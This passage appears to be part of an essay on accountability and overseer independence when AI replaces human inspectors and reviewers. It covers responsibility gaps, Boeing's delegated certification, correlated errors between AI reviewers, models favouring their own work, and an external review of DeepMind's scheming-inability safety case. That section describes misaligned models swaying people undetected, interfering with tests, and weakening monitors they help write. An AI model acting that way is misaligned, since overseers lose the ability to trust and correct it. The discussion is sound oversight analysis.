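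Blame is also hard to assign when a machine can be copied. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks whether one would hold all versions of a machine responsible for what one of them did. It outlines a possible progression in which the law treats an AI agent first as an artefact, then as a minor, and only later as a responsible individual. While the agent was treated as a minor, people would presumably still have to supervise it and answer for much of what it did.

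Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer robots* that we can hold a machine responsible only if we can punish it, and that we can punish it only if it can suffer in a way that we find morally compelling. If we discovered that we had punished the wrong machine, we would owe it recompense. Armies want robots so that they can avoid risking soldiers' lives, but losing a robot that could suffer in this way would be as bad as losing a soldier.

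The same applies to inspectors. An agency may want a machine that works all night without pay in dangerous lift shafts, and that it can delete when a better version comes out. If so, it has reason to prefer one that is not a moral agent in Sparrow's sense. One could question his link between responsibility and suffering, since a being might understand its duties perfectly without being able to suffer, but it would then be hard to say what punishing it achieved.

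### The responsibility gap

Matthias introduced the term *responsibility gap* for cases in which a learning machine causes harm and nobody had enough control over it to deserve the blame. In his example of the ordinary rule, someone who uses a candle properly and still burns his house down is responsible, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to explode. An operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user by telling the user what to expect, but nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its behaviour as it learns.

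One of Matthias's examples is a lift whose software adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the software had changed its own settings since installation. The software learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias adds that a statistic such as "97% of elevators" running close to their best does not establish who is responsible when one goes wrong.

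Sparrow also finds nobody to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. The programmers may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets. The commanding officer did not choose the target, and nobody can punish the weapon. Sparrow compares such weapons with child soldiers, who can make decisions but are too young to understand fully what they have done. He doubts that requiring human approval will solve the problem for long, because battles are becoming too fast for people to approve each target. Even a pilot who approves every target may depend on a computer to tell friend from foe.

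According to *Responsibility Gaps*, a review of the debate, a gap may leave victims without compensation, an apology or even an explanation. Each of these losses may have its own remedy. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into four gaps. A gap in *culpability* means that nobody deserves blame. A gap in *moral accountability* means that people cannot explain what their system did. A gap in *public accountability* means that citizens cannot get an explanation from officials. A gap in *active responsibility* means that the people who build and use the system do not see preventing harm as their job.

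Matthias treats blame and payment together, but he is less convincing about payment. The law can make people pay for harm they did not choose or foresee. Dog owners, for example, may have to pay for harm their dogs cause even if the owners were not careless.

Matthias's argument about blame is stronger, but it gives too little attention to a human decision that came before the machine's. Although nobody decided to strand the executive, someone decided to install a lift that learns by making mistakes. Matthias admits in his notes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, that society may choose a risky technology for its benefits, and that there may be no safe alternative. The last point could be true of a vehicle that has to steer itself on Mars, but a city that distrusts its inspection program can send a human inspector instead.

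### Hiding behind the machine

People who decide to use a machine may prefer not to discuss the decision. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, a 2021 book chapter by Rubel, Castro and Pham, compares one way of avoiding the discussion to money laundering. In its example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject but fears colleagues' anger. The head appoints a committee of people known to want the same thing, then tells anyone who complains that the committee decided.

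The chapter defines *agency laundering* by five conditions. Someone is responsible for a matter, gives another person or thing a part in it, and credits that person or thing with qualities such as neutrality or reliability. This obscures the responsible person's part, so they fail to account properly for what happened. Honest delegation doesn't meet the last condition. A head who appointed the same committee out of a belief in democratic government would owe colleagues an explanation and could give one.

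Houston's school district used software called EVAAS to decide which teachers were ineffective, and dismissed teachers partly on that basis. The district defended the software as a reliable measure of students' progress. But the American Statistical Association has pointed out that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on the test scores that such software uses. A teacher who asked why she had lost her job therefore got an answer about her students. The district had chosen to judge her by their scores, and it owed her a defence of that choice.

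The chapter contrasts Houston with the case of Eric Loomis, whose judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely offenders are to reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A judge must have independent reasons for the sentence, and so must be able to explain it without citing the program. Rubel, Castro and Pham acknowledge that the judge might have thought of his reasons only after seeing the score.

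They also warn that claiming a responsibility gap can be a way to launder agency. Suppose a company sells a robot toy that learns to move around the home, but never tests whether it might knock over a small child. If a child is hurt, the company may say that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do. But it could have tested the toy or decided not to sell it. Similarly, a lift authority that chooses a lenient program to please landlords can't excuse itself by telling tenants that the program rated their lift safe.

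### What penalties are for

Some people think that something that can't be punished is unfit for a responsible office, however open its employers are. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) give the most careful version of this argument in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*. Government offices use rewards and penalties, such as promotion and dismissal, to make their staff follow the rules. These work because people care about their income, their status and how they spend their limited lives. Schmitz and Bryson require that an official be reliably averse to penalties and able to understand and discuss its duties, but they don't require proof that it is conscious.

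Engineers can build a program that responds to penalties, but they can just as easily make it stop responding or erase its memory of the penalties. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders suggested that people could censure a misbehaving program by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Schmitz and Bryson consider this no more a punishment than swatting a fly.

They are right about the software, but it is less clear that an inspector must be punishable. Penalties are necessary largely because employees have interests of their own. An inspector may want to go home early on a Friday, and the risk of losing her job gives her a reason to climb into the last shaft anyway. If a program has no such wishes, it doesn't need the threat. Correcting the program after a mistake may prevent another more reliably than fining an inspector would.

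However, the officials who choose the program have their own interests. They may want to save money or avoid closing lifts in an election year. The argument is therefore a good reason to make them liable to penalties, but a much weaker reason to keep people inspecting every lift. It also doesn't address a victim's belief that whoever made the mistake should suffer for it.

### Answering for the appointment

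Miller himself places accountability with a robot's operators, designers and owners, because he thinks a robot cannot justify its conduct to anyone. *Proxy Responsibility*, by Miguel Garcia-Godinez, helps show what these people would have to answer for. He separates blame from the duty to compensate when a proxy acts for someone else, the *principal*. If a man sells a defective house through an estate agent, and both knew or should have known about the defect, both deserve blame. A good excuse, such as ignorance that was nobody's fault, can reduce or remove their blame.

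Who owes compensation depends on whether the proxy acted within the power the principal granted. If a spokesperson makes a damaging announcement that her company authorised, the company must compensate the people harmed. If she ignores her instructions, she must compensate them, although the company may also be liable for supervising her badly.

Like Ludwig's account, this theory requires a proxy to be an agent, so it may not apply to a machine. Garcia-Godinez says that a dog cannot be its owner's proxy, since nobody can authorise a dog to do anything. If a program is not an agent either, the agency that uses it can't share the blame with the program, or claim that the program exceeded its powers and should pay for the damage. The agency may still be able to share the cost with other people. In one of Garcia-Godinez's examples, a company hires a firm to set up an AI system that later breaks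 data-protection rules. The firm has to pay for the damage, and the company may have to pay as well if it failed to supervise the firm.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could fill the gap by accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous machine does. They call this "blank check" responsibility. It would provide someone to blame, but she might not deserve it. Schmitz and Bryson use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zones" for overseers who take the blame for machines they had no real way of controlling. Blank check responsibility would be fair only if the person who signs had enough information to judge the machine and enough power to refuse it.

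Schmitz and Bryson's own framework comes close to this. They regard AI in a government office as part of the institution's structure, like its procedures and chain of command, rather than as a simple tool or a moral agent. The parts of this structure affect what officials do but aren't responsible for anything. When people mistakenly treat the AI as responsible, they create what Schmitz and Bryson call an "ethics sink", where responsibility disappears.

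They set three conditions for using AI. There must be clear and just lines of accountability that end with human beings. Those people must be able to verify that the system works correctly. And AI must not undermine the office's faithful application of the law or its ability to provide long-term stability. That stability depends partly on officials having different moral outlooks, so that somebody is likely to question or report a bad instruction. Like Frost's worry about officials' discussions, this is mainly a reason not to automate a whole office.

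The condition about verification is harder to meet than Schmitz and Bryson suggest. They think officials can always check a system's results, even if they cannot follow how it reached them. For example, if a program marks the disputed points in two documents, a clerk can read the documents and see whether it is right. But to check a lift's safety certificate, someone would have to climb into the shaft, and as Matthias says about his cancer program, nobody would need the machine if an expert were available to check every result. If the agency had people recheck a random sample of lifts, its chief inspector could answer for the program's error rate, but she would still know nothing about most of the lifts.

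### An automated inspector passes a faulty lift

Suppose a city replaces most of its lift inspectors with a program that reads cameras and sensors in every shaft. In March the program passes the lift in a block of flats. In April the brake fails to hold, the car moves while a tenant is stepping out, and she breaks her leg. The brake lining had worn away, but the sensor measuring it had come loose and had given exactly the same reading for eleven months.

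The tenant first wants to know what happened. The program's records may show this more reliably than a human inspector's account, since he might not remember the lift and would have a reason to lie about it. But the program must have been keeping those records before the accident. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes a system for recording what AI agents do so that investigators can trace the cause of a particular harm. Even perfect records would not explain why the city relied on a program that accepted readings in which a brake lining never wore down. The chief inspector has to explain that, and she can do so only if she knew how the program treated suspicious readings or can say why she did not know.

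An apology is harder to provide. The program could print one, but the tenant would have no reason to think the program was sorry. The chief inspector can sincerely apologise for her agency, and for her own choices if they were bad. If she chose carefully, she can only express regret about those choices, whereas an inspector who had failed to check the brake could apologise for that. Tenants do lose something when a program replaces the inspector, though they already lose it when a careful inspector misses a fault that nobody could have seen.

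Dismissal has a similar limitation. The city can withdraw or correct the program, which would protect passengers in every lift it inspects, whereas dismissing one bad inspector would protect only the people on his round. But nobody suffers when the city withdraws a program, so withdrawal may not satisfy the tenant.

Whether the chief inspector should lose her job depends on what she did. If she tested the program thoroughly, had people recheck one lift in fifty, and investigated every disagreement, the accident may be like one Matthias describes, in which a technician steering a vehicle on Mars loses it in a sandstorm because his signals take twenty minutes to arrive. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible for such a loss, and that society should bear the cost. If instead she bought the program because it closed fewer lifts, and then cancelled the rechecks to save money, she deserves blame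 even though she had never heard of this lift.

Payment causes the least difficulty. A program has no money, but a salaried inspector could seldom pay for a serious injury either. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), American courts handling accidents with self-driving cars have treated the car as an object that can't be responsible, and have examined what the driver, the company behind the driving system and others in the supply chain did. The tenant could likewise sue the building's owner, the city and the maker of the sensor. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the harder case of an AI agent that causes harm but has no identifiable owner. A legislature could prevent this in inspections by recognising a machine's certificates only if a named and insured body had accepted liability for them.

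So the tenant can get an explanation and compensation, and if someone was careless, she can get them dismissed. But one person now answers for all twelve thousand lifts in the city, where forty inspectors might each have answered for three hundred. The chief inspector can't know every lift, so the tenant has to judge her by how she chose and monitored the program. The inspector's explanation would be much harder to believe if she had leased the program from the company that made the lift.

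## Safety certification and the overseer's independence

If the chief inspector leased her program from the company that makes the city's lifts, the tenants would have good reason to trust it less than an identical copy leased from a university. Even if the two programs have minds, their minds would be no different from each other. Sending a person instead would not help if that person were the lift maker's son-in-law. The tenants object to the overseer's ties to the company it oversees, which a human inspector can have and a machine might lack.

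The substitution test takes it as given that the output is correct, so it doesn't show why independence matters. As long as the tenants cannot check the lifts themselves, they, like the buyer of a kettle, rely on the certifier's independence as evidence that the output is correct.

### Interest, control and error

"Independent" can mean several things. An overseer has *independence of interest* if it has nothing to gain or lose from the verdict. An inspector who owns shares in the lift company lacks it, as does one who hopes to work there. *Independence of control* means the company cannot direct the overseer, replace it or decide what it gets to see. *Independence of error* means the overseer does not tend to be wrong in the same cases as the company.

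An overseer can be independent in some ways but not in others. If a rival manufacturer inspected a company's lifts, the company would not control the inspection, but the rival would profit from failing them. A retired engineer on a state pension may have nothing to gain and nobody to fear. But if she trained at the lift company forty years ago, she may share its belief that a certain brake never wears out, and pass a dangerous lift in good faith.

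A program has no profit motive, so its independence of interest depends on the people who train it, sell it and set its pass mark. Its independence of control is easier to lose than a person's. A lift company would need time to corrupt forty inspectors, whereas a vendor could change every verdict in the city with one update. But the city could protect the program in ways it can't protect an inspector who socializes with the lift maker. It could keep the program on its own computers, deny the lift maker any access, and verify each morning that nobody had altered the file.

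### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, approves an airliner's design with a *type certificate* and then approves each aircraft built to that design with an *airworthiness certificate*. Federal law has long let the FAA delegate much of the work for both certificates to private individuals, mostly engineers who work for the manufacturers. Delegation makes sense because the FAA could hardly hire enough specialists to check every part of a modern airliner, and the people who know a new system best are usually the ones who designed it.

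Under the older form of delegation, the FAA appointed individual engineers at a company. In 2005 it adopted rules for Organization Designation Authorization, which let it authorise a unit inside the company instead. The company picked and managed the unit's members. By the time of the 737 MAX inquiries, Boeing's unit had roughly 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. The aircraft carried two such sensors, but the software relied on only one. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings and the software pushed the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

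Several official inquiries examined how the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of US and foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who were doing the FAA's work. In September 2020, the final report by the House transportation committee's majority staff cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey of employees in this role. Of those who answered, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

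The committee's staff also found that Boeing had not passed on important facts to the FAA. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the agency, although some of the employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about it. Delegation was attractive because these employees had such knowledge, but they also worked for a company with a delivery schedule.

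Having civil servants do all the certification work would not necessarily have protected it from industry pressure. The House staff described FAA managers, themselves on government salaries, who overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected to the cost of better protecting the rudder cables.

Boeing also wrongly assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a false MCAS activation within a few seconds, an assumption that the FAA's guidance permitted. In September 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, noted that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope when the failed sensor also set off several other alarms. An FAA engineer under no pressure, applying the same guidance to the same documents, might well have accepted Boeing's assumption.

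In January 2020, a special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation judged the delegation system effective and warned that radical changes could damage the collaboration on which aviation's safety record depends. That record is excellent, but it doesn't show that employees felt free to report bad news, and Boeing's own survey suggests that many did not.

### What Congress changed

Congress let the FAA continue delegating and tried to protect the people who do the delegated work. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, the FAA must approve each new member a company selects for its unit. Supervisors who interfere with a member's work face civil penalties, and members may speak to the FAA directly. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. Before the FAA delegates certain findings about critical design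 features, it must validate the assumptions about how people will respond itself.

Most of these measures concern control. The rule about human responses addresses shared error by making someone outside the company examine an assumption that everyone inside may take for granted. Congress did little about interest, and Boeing still pays the engineers. An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit to make retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings.

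The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, it announced that it and Boeing would issue these certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to watch production more closely.

Independent final approval adds little if the person signing has no independent way of finding faults. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because factory workers had not refitted four bolts. The FAA had by then been issuing every 737 MAX airworthiness certificate itself for more than four years, so one of its own staff had approved that aircraft. Nobody could see that the bolts were missing because the cabin wall covered the area.

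### What a second reviewer adds

The value of a second check depends on how many faults it finds that the first check missed. Suppose a set of designs contains 1,000 faults and each of two reviewers misses 10% of them, or 100 faults. If the second reviewer's errors are independent of the first's, she also misses 10% of the 100 faults that the first reviewer missed, so 10 get past both. If the two reviewers miss exactly the same faults, the second review catches none of those 100.

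The general rule for reviewers A and B is:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

When two reviewers, A and B, each miss 10% of faults, 1% of faults get past both if their errors are independent, and 10% do if they miss the same faults. If B misses half of what A missed, 5% get through. The share can fall below 1% if B is especially good at spotting what A overlooks.

A less accurate reviewer can be the better choice for a second review if their misses are independent of the first reviewer's. Suppose reviewer A misses 10% of faults. A second reviewer who misses 20% of all faults, independently of A, leaves 2% undetected. One who misses only 10% overall, but half of the faults that A missed, leaves 5%. Similarly, an agency that has tested two programs separately and found that each misses 10% still does not know whether the pair will miss 1% or 10%. To find out, it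 has to plant faults and count how many get past both.

Overseers can make the same error without colluding. Two inspectors from different countries will both miss a crack behind a panel that neither opens. With MCAS, the shared guidance on pilots' reactions had much the same effect.

### AI reviewing AI

A company that builds an AI model may use a second model to review the first one's work or behaviour, since people cannot read everything it produces. The company wants a favourable verdict, and if it trained both models, it has complete control over the reviewer and could retrain it until the first model passed. ISO/IEC would count such a review as first-party, as they do when a kettle maker hires an outside reviewer but controls its work.

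Independence of error is harder to secure, because it could be missing even if everyone involved were honest. Two copies of one model share the same *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Different instructions and tools will make the copies' mistakes differ a little, so in the example above the share of faults that both miss is probably between 1% and 10%. But every copy shares any blind spot in the weights, so having a hundred copies vote would not remove it.

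Choosing a reviewer from another company may help less than hoped, since the companies train their models on much of the same text. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. These models are now old, but the pattern is worrying because it suggests that as models improve, a second reviewer may be more likely to share the first one's errors.

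A model may also favour its own work. The research group Epoch AI has been testing whether models can do its staff's jobs, using tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models scored 65% on average when graders applied the standards they expect of human work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two newer ones named in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

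The model probably overrates its own work because whatever made it write a weak paragraph also makes the paragraph look good to it afterwards. It has no reputation to protect, but the effect on anyone relying on the review is much the same as if a person had reviewed their own work out of vanity or with a conflict of interest. The finding is limited as evidence about safety, because Epoch's tasks come from a research office, and a model that overrates its own report might still notice a missing guard rail in someone else's design. People overrate their own work too, which is why journals do not ask authors to referee their own papers, but this does not mean that humans cannot referee other people's.

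A regulator could build an AI reviewer that was more independent than Boeing's engineers were. It could choose a model from a developer with no stake in the product, run it on the regulator's own computers, give it the evidence directly, and pay the developer the same regardless of the verdict. The reviewer would also not be subject to layoff rankings. These arrangements could largely secure independence of interest and control, but the regulator would still need to test for independence of error.

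Whether the reviewer is a person or a model matters here, though indirectly. People and language models learn in very different ways, so a person will probably catch some faults that every available model misses, and a model will probably catch some that people miss. This is a reason to include a human reviewer even if models are more accurate on average, and to include a model where people now review each other. That reason depends on how much their errors differ, so it could weaken or disappear. For example, a person who reads only the model's summary of a design is likely to miss whatever the summary leaves out.

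### An outside review of a safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), shows what reviewers outside a company can find. Google DeepMind had published a safety case in which it argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it were *misaligned*, meaning that it pursued aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that to cause such harm under normal oversight, a model would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and understand its own situation well enough to exploit it. DeepMind's tests indicated that Gemini could not do both.

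Six reviewers worked on the case for about one day a week over three months. They tried to show that the system was *not* safe, to counter the tendency of a safety case's authors to look for evidence that it is. They also assessed several questions separately before discussing them so that one person's opinion would not influence the others, which is a way to keep their errors independent.

Barrett and colleagues first object that DeepMind says little about the human oversight it relies on. In its published case, DeepMind does not specify who reviews the model's work, who can stop it or how quickly. It assumes that the oversight that keeps human employees from causing severe harm would restrain a model equally well. They reply that employees have caused severe harm under ordinary oversight, even without trying to evade it. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software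 that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers.

A model also differs from an employee in ways that make it harder to oversee. It works faster and may produce more than anyone can read, and many copies may fail in the same way at once. The people who check it get tired, hurry and come to trust it. In one DeepMind test, models swayed people's decisions undetected between 35% and 56% of the time. The reviewers add that if AI systems help write the software that later monitors AI systems, the monitoring is no longer an independent safeguard. Boeing could pressure its overseers because it employed them, but a model that helps write its own monitor could weaken it by writing bad code.

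The reviewers' other main objection is to relying on product tests alone. A test result applies only to the version tested, and companies keep updating their models. The testing software may have faults, or the model may interfere with it. Even a sound result does not show whether the company will maintain its oversight under commercial pressure, or whether its safety staff are competent. Barrett and colleagues point out that aviation, nuclear power and medicine never rely on product testing alone, but also examine how an organisation works.

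The reviewers also found correlated error in the tests. DeepMind had used eleven tests of whether the model understood its situation, but nine of them were essentially the same test of whether it would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task. The reviewers estimated that about three of the eleven were truly distinct. If the nine similar tests share a flaw, passing all of them is hardly more reassuring than passing one.

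These criticisms show that DeepMind had not established its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had based any decision on the safety case or had published it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard that a real deployment would require. They also worked almost entirely from published documents, so some of what they found missing may exist inside the company. Outside reviewers are more independent but see less of the evidence, unless someone has the power to make the company show them more.

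### Who hires the auditor

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord calls for internal controls on the most advanced models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board to receive all the reports. The accord is voluntary, but President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

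According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies agreed in early December to hire their auditors by 31 December. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. Each company hires, and presumably pays, its own auditors. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that this leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

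In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in *Fortune*, Desai (2026) adds that the accord does not specify who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could assess controls it helped design, or agree to a narrow scope that excludes the worst risks. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the gap she describes is real.

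Economists have tested how much it matters who appoints and pays an auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them a set fee from a central fund, and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories responded by polluting less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of the payment from that of the rechecks. But both groups of auditors were people with similar training, and their reports differed because of their relation to the factory.

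The AI companies' arrangement looks more like Gujarat's old system. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The company can also influence the verdict by deciding what the auditor may see, and an auditor who mainly reruns the company's own tests will miss whatever those tests miss. The board committee may help with the first two problems if its members are independent of the managers who want to release the model, although they still owe duties to the company's shareholders.

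The accord also provides no equivalent of the FAA, which resumed issuing airworthiness certificates itself when it lost confidence in Boeing. If an AI company's auditor is too lenient, the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to replace the auditor, and the company's own officers still decide whether to release a model.

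## Evidence on the accuracy of automated and human judgement

An independent auditor can still make mistakes, so anyone choosing between a human overseer, a program and a combination of the two will want to know which makes the fewest. Researchers have compared them in courts, hospitals and government offices.

Most of these experiments score outputs by counting how often each performer's judgement matched an answer fixed in advance or the eventual outcome. This count cannot show whether the performer was entitled to decide. Zhu and Cai (2026) note in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that an AI agent's action may match the answer key even though nobody authorised it.

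### Machines against judges

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court, so the decision was largely a forecast. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a program on several years of New York City cases and compared its forecasts with the judges' decisions.

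Comparing the program with the judges is hard because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. A defendant whom the judge jailed but the program would have released might not have behaved like released defendants with similar records, since the judge may have noticed something in court that isn't in the file. A boiler agency likewise never learns whether the boilers it refused would have burst.

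Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random, and that some judges are more lenient than others. They began with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, because those defendants' later behaviour is on record. The program then picked the riskiest of them for jail, until the total share of defendants jailed matched that of a stricter judge. The researchers compared the people still free with those whom stricter judges had released, so they never had to guess how a jailed person would have behaved. The program chose better than the stricter judges did.

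In a broader simulation, which requires assumptions about the jailed defendants, the program could cut crime (mainly failure to return to court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) cites this work as evidence that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges.

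No judge had used the program, and judges may have had other aims than the one it predicted. Kleinberg and colleagues considered the second possibility and found that the program could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities. But a judge who releases a mother because her children have no one else to look after them has not necessarily made a bad forecast.

In a more recent experiment on legal reasoning, Posner and Saran (2025, *Judge AI*) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy for the defendant, while the reverse was true of the judges' decisions. Law students who had taken part in the same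 experiment as the judges decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran had little success prompting the model to behave more like a judge.

Posner and Saran's next experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. Both were asked which state's law applied to an accident in which a driver injured a friend who was a passenger. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, Posner and Saran varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a fixed rule or a looser standard. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

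GPT-5 is probably the better judge for this kind of question. The experiments do not establish that it is better in general, because they count a decision as correct when it matches the researchers' reading of the law. Norton and Rapoport (2025), in *I’ll Be the Judge of That!*, quote Posner and Saran's own suggestion that departing from the rules may be one of the strengths of human judges. If so, a judge with a perfect score would sometimes be too rigid. Posner does not expect models to replace judges soon, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of a lecture he gave.

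Rigidity is less of a drawback in much safety work. If a boiler wall must be at least eight millimetres thick, an inspector who is swayed by the owner's money troubles does the job worse. Where the legal test is only whether a risk is "acceptable", it is unclear what a score of 100% would mean.

Models may also disagree about such questions. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five leading models gave advice 158,388 times on whether to break a contract when a better deal came along and the other side could be fully compensated. Legal scholars have argued about this for decades. In the basic version of the experiment, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Both models are now old, but an agency that lets "AI" decide what is acceptable would still have to choose among newer ones,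 and that choice may settle the policy.

An agency could instead ask a model to predict what ordinary people would find reasonable. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) compared people and models in randomised experiments on several legal questions, with more than 10,000 simulated judgements. Some models reproduced both people's answers and the pattern of those answers. For example, both people and these models gave more weight to social cues than to economic efficiency when judging carelessness, although legal textbooks recommend the opposite. Such a model would help a lift inspector decide what is "reasonably safe", but it would also reproduce whatever mistakes people make about unfamiliar dangers.

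Models have done less well at judging research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built TASTE, a test in which a model must identify which of two proposals for AI safety experiments experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the test keeps only the 92 pairs on which they felt strongly. Human researchers would agree with the recorded preference an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which now has a successor, matched it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

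That is weak performance on a task close to an oversight judgement. But the answer key consists of people's preferences, so a model that judged proposals better than the researchers did would be marked wrong whenever it disagreed with them. Finding out who was right would require running the experiments.

### Letting people override the machine

An institution could use both a program and an inspector. If they make different mistakes, they might do better together than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments to test this. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians usually call a small effect.

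When people were more accurate than the AI, combining the two tended to produce better results than people alone, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person tended to make the results worse. The losses were mostly in tasks that required choosing between options. Results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing. Showing people the AI's confidence level or an explanation of its advice made no clear difference.

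The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of them used far weaker programs than today's. This does little to strengthen the case for human oversight, because programs will outperform people on more decisions as they improve, and adding a person made the results worse on decisions where the program was better.

Simple arithmetic helps explain why overriding is hard to do well. For a verdict of pass or fail, when a person may reverse the program:

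final accuracy = program's accuracy + share of cases overridden × (share of overrides that are right − share that are wrong)

Suppose a program is right about 90 lifts in 100, and an inspector reverses its decision on ten. If she is right about three of those ten, she corrects three mistakes and adds seven, so the final decisions are right for 86 lifts. At least half of her reversals must be right to keep accuracy from falling. Since the program is wrong about one lift in ten, she must pick out cases where it is at least five times as likely as usual to be wrong. This treats all mistakes as equally bad. An agency that would rather close several safe lifts than pass one with bad brakes could accept a lower success rate when she fails a lift that the program passed, but not when she passes one that it failed.

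Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who saw a program's recommendation and could override it. They had to allow for the missing outcomes of people the judges had jailed. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the program when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the program, and seemed to use relevant information that it lacked and to react less to vivid recent events.

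For a time, a technical fault made the child welfare screening program in Allegheny County show staff wrong scores for some of the families it assessed. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them which scores were wrong, but they had the caller's account of the child, which was not available to the program.

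Together, these two studies suggest that overriding a program works when the person has relevant information that the program lacks. An inspector who has heard the brake scrape in the lift shaft is well placed to overrule a program that used only sensor readings, but an inspector in an office with the same readings and less time probably isn't. The Dutch officials who reviewed benefit claims without knowing what had produced the risk scores were in much the same position as the inspector in the office.

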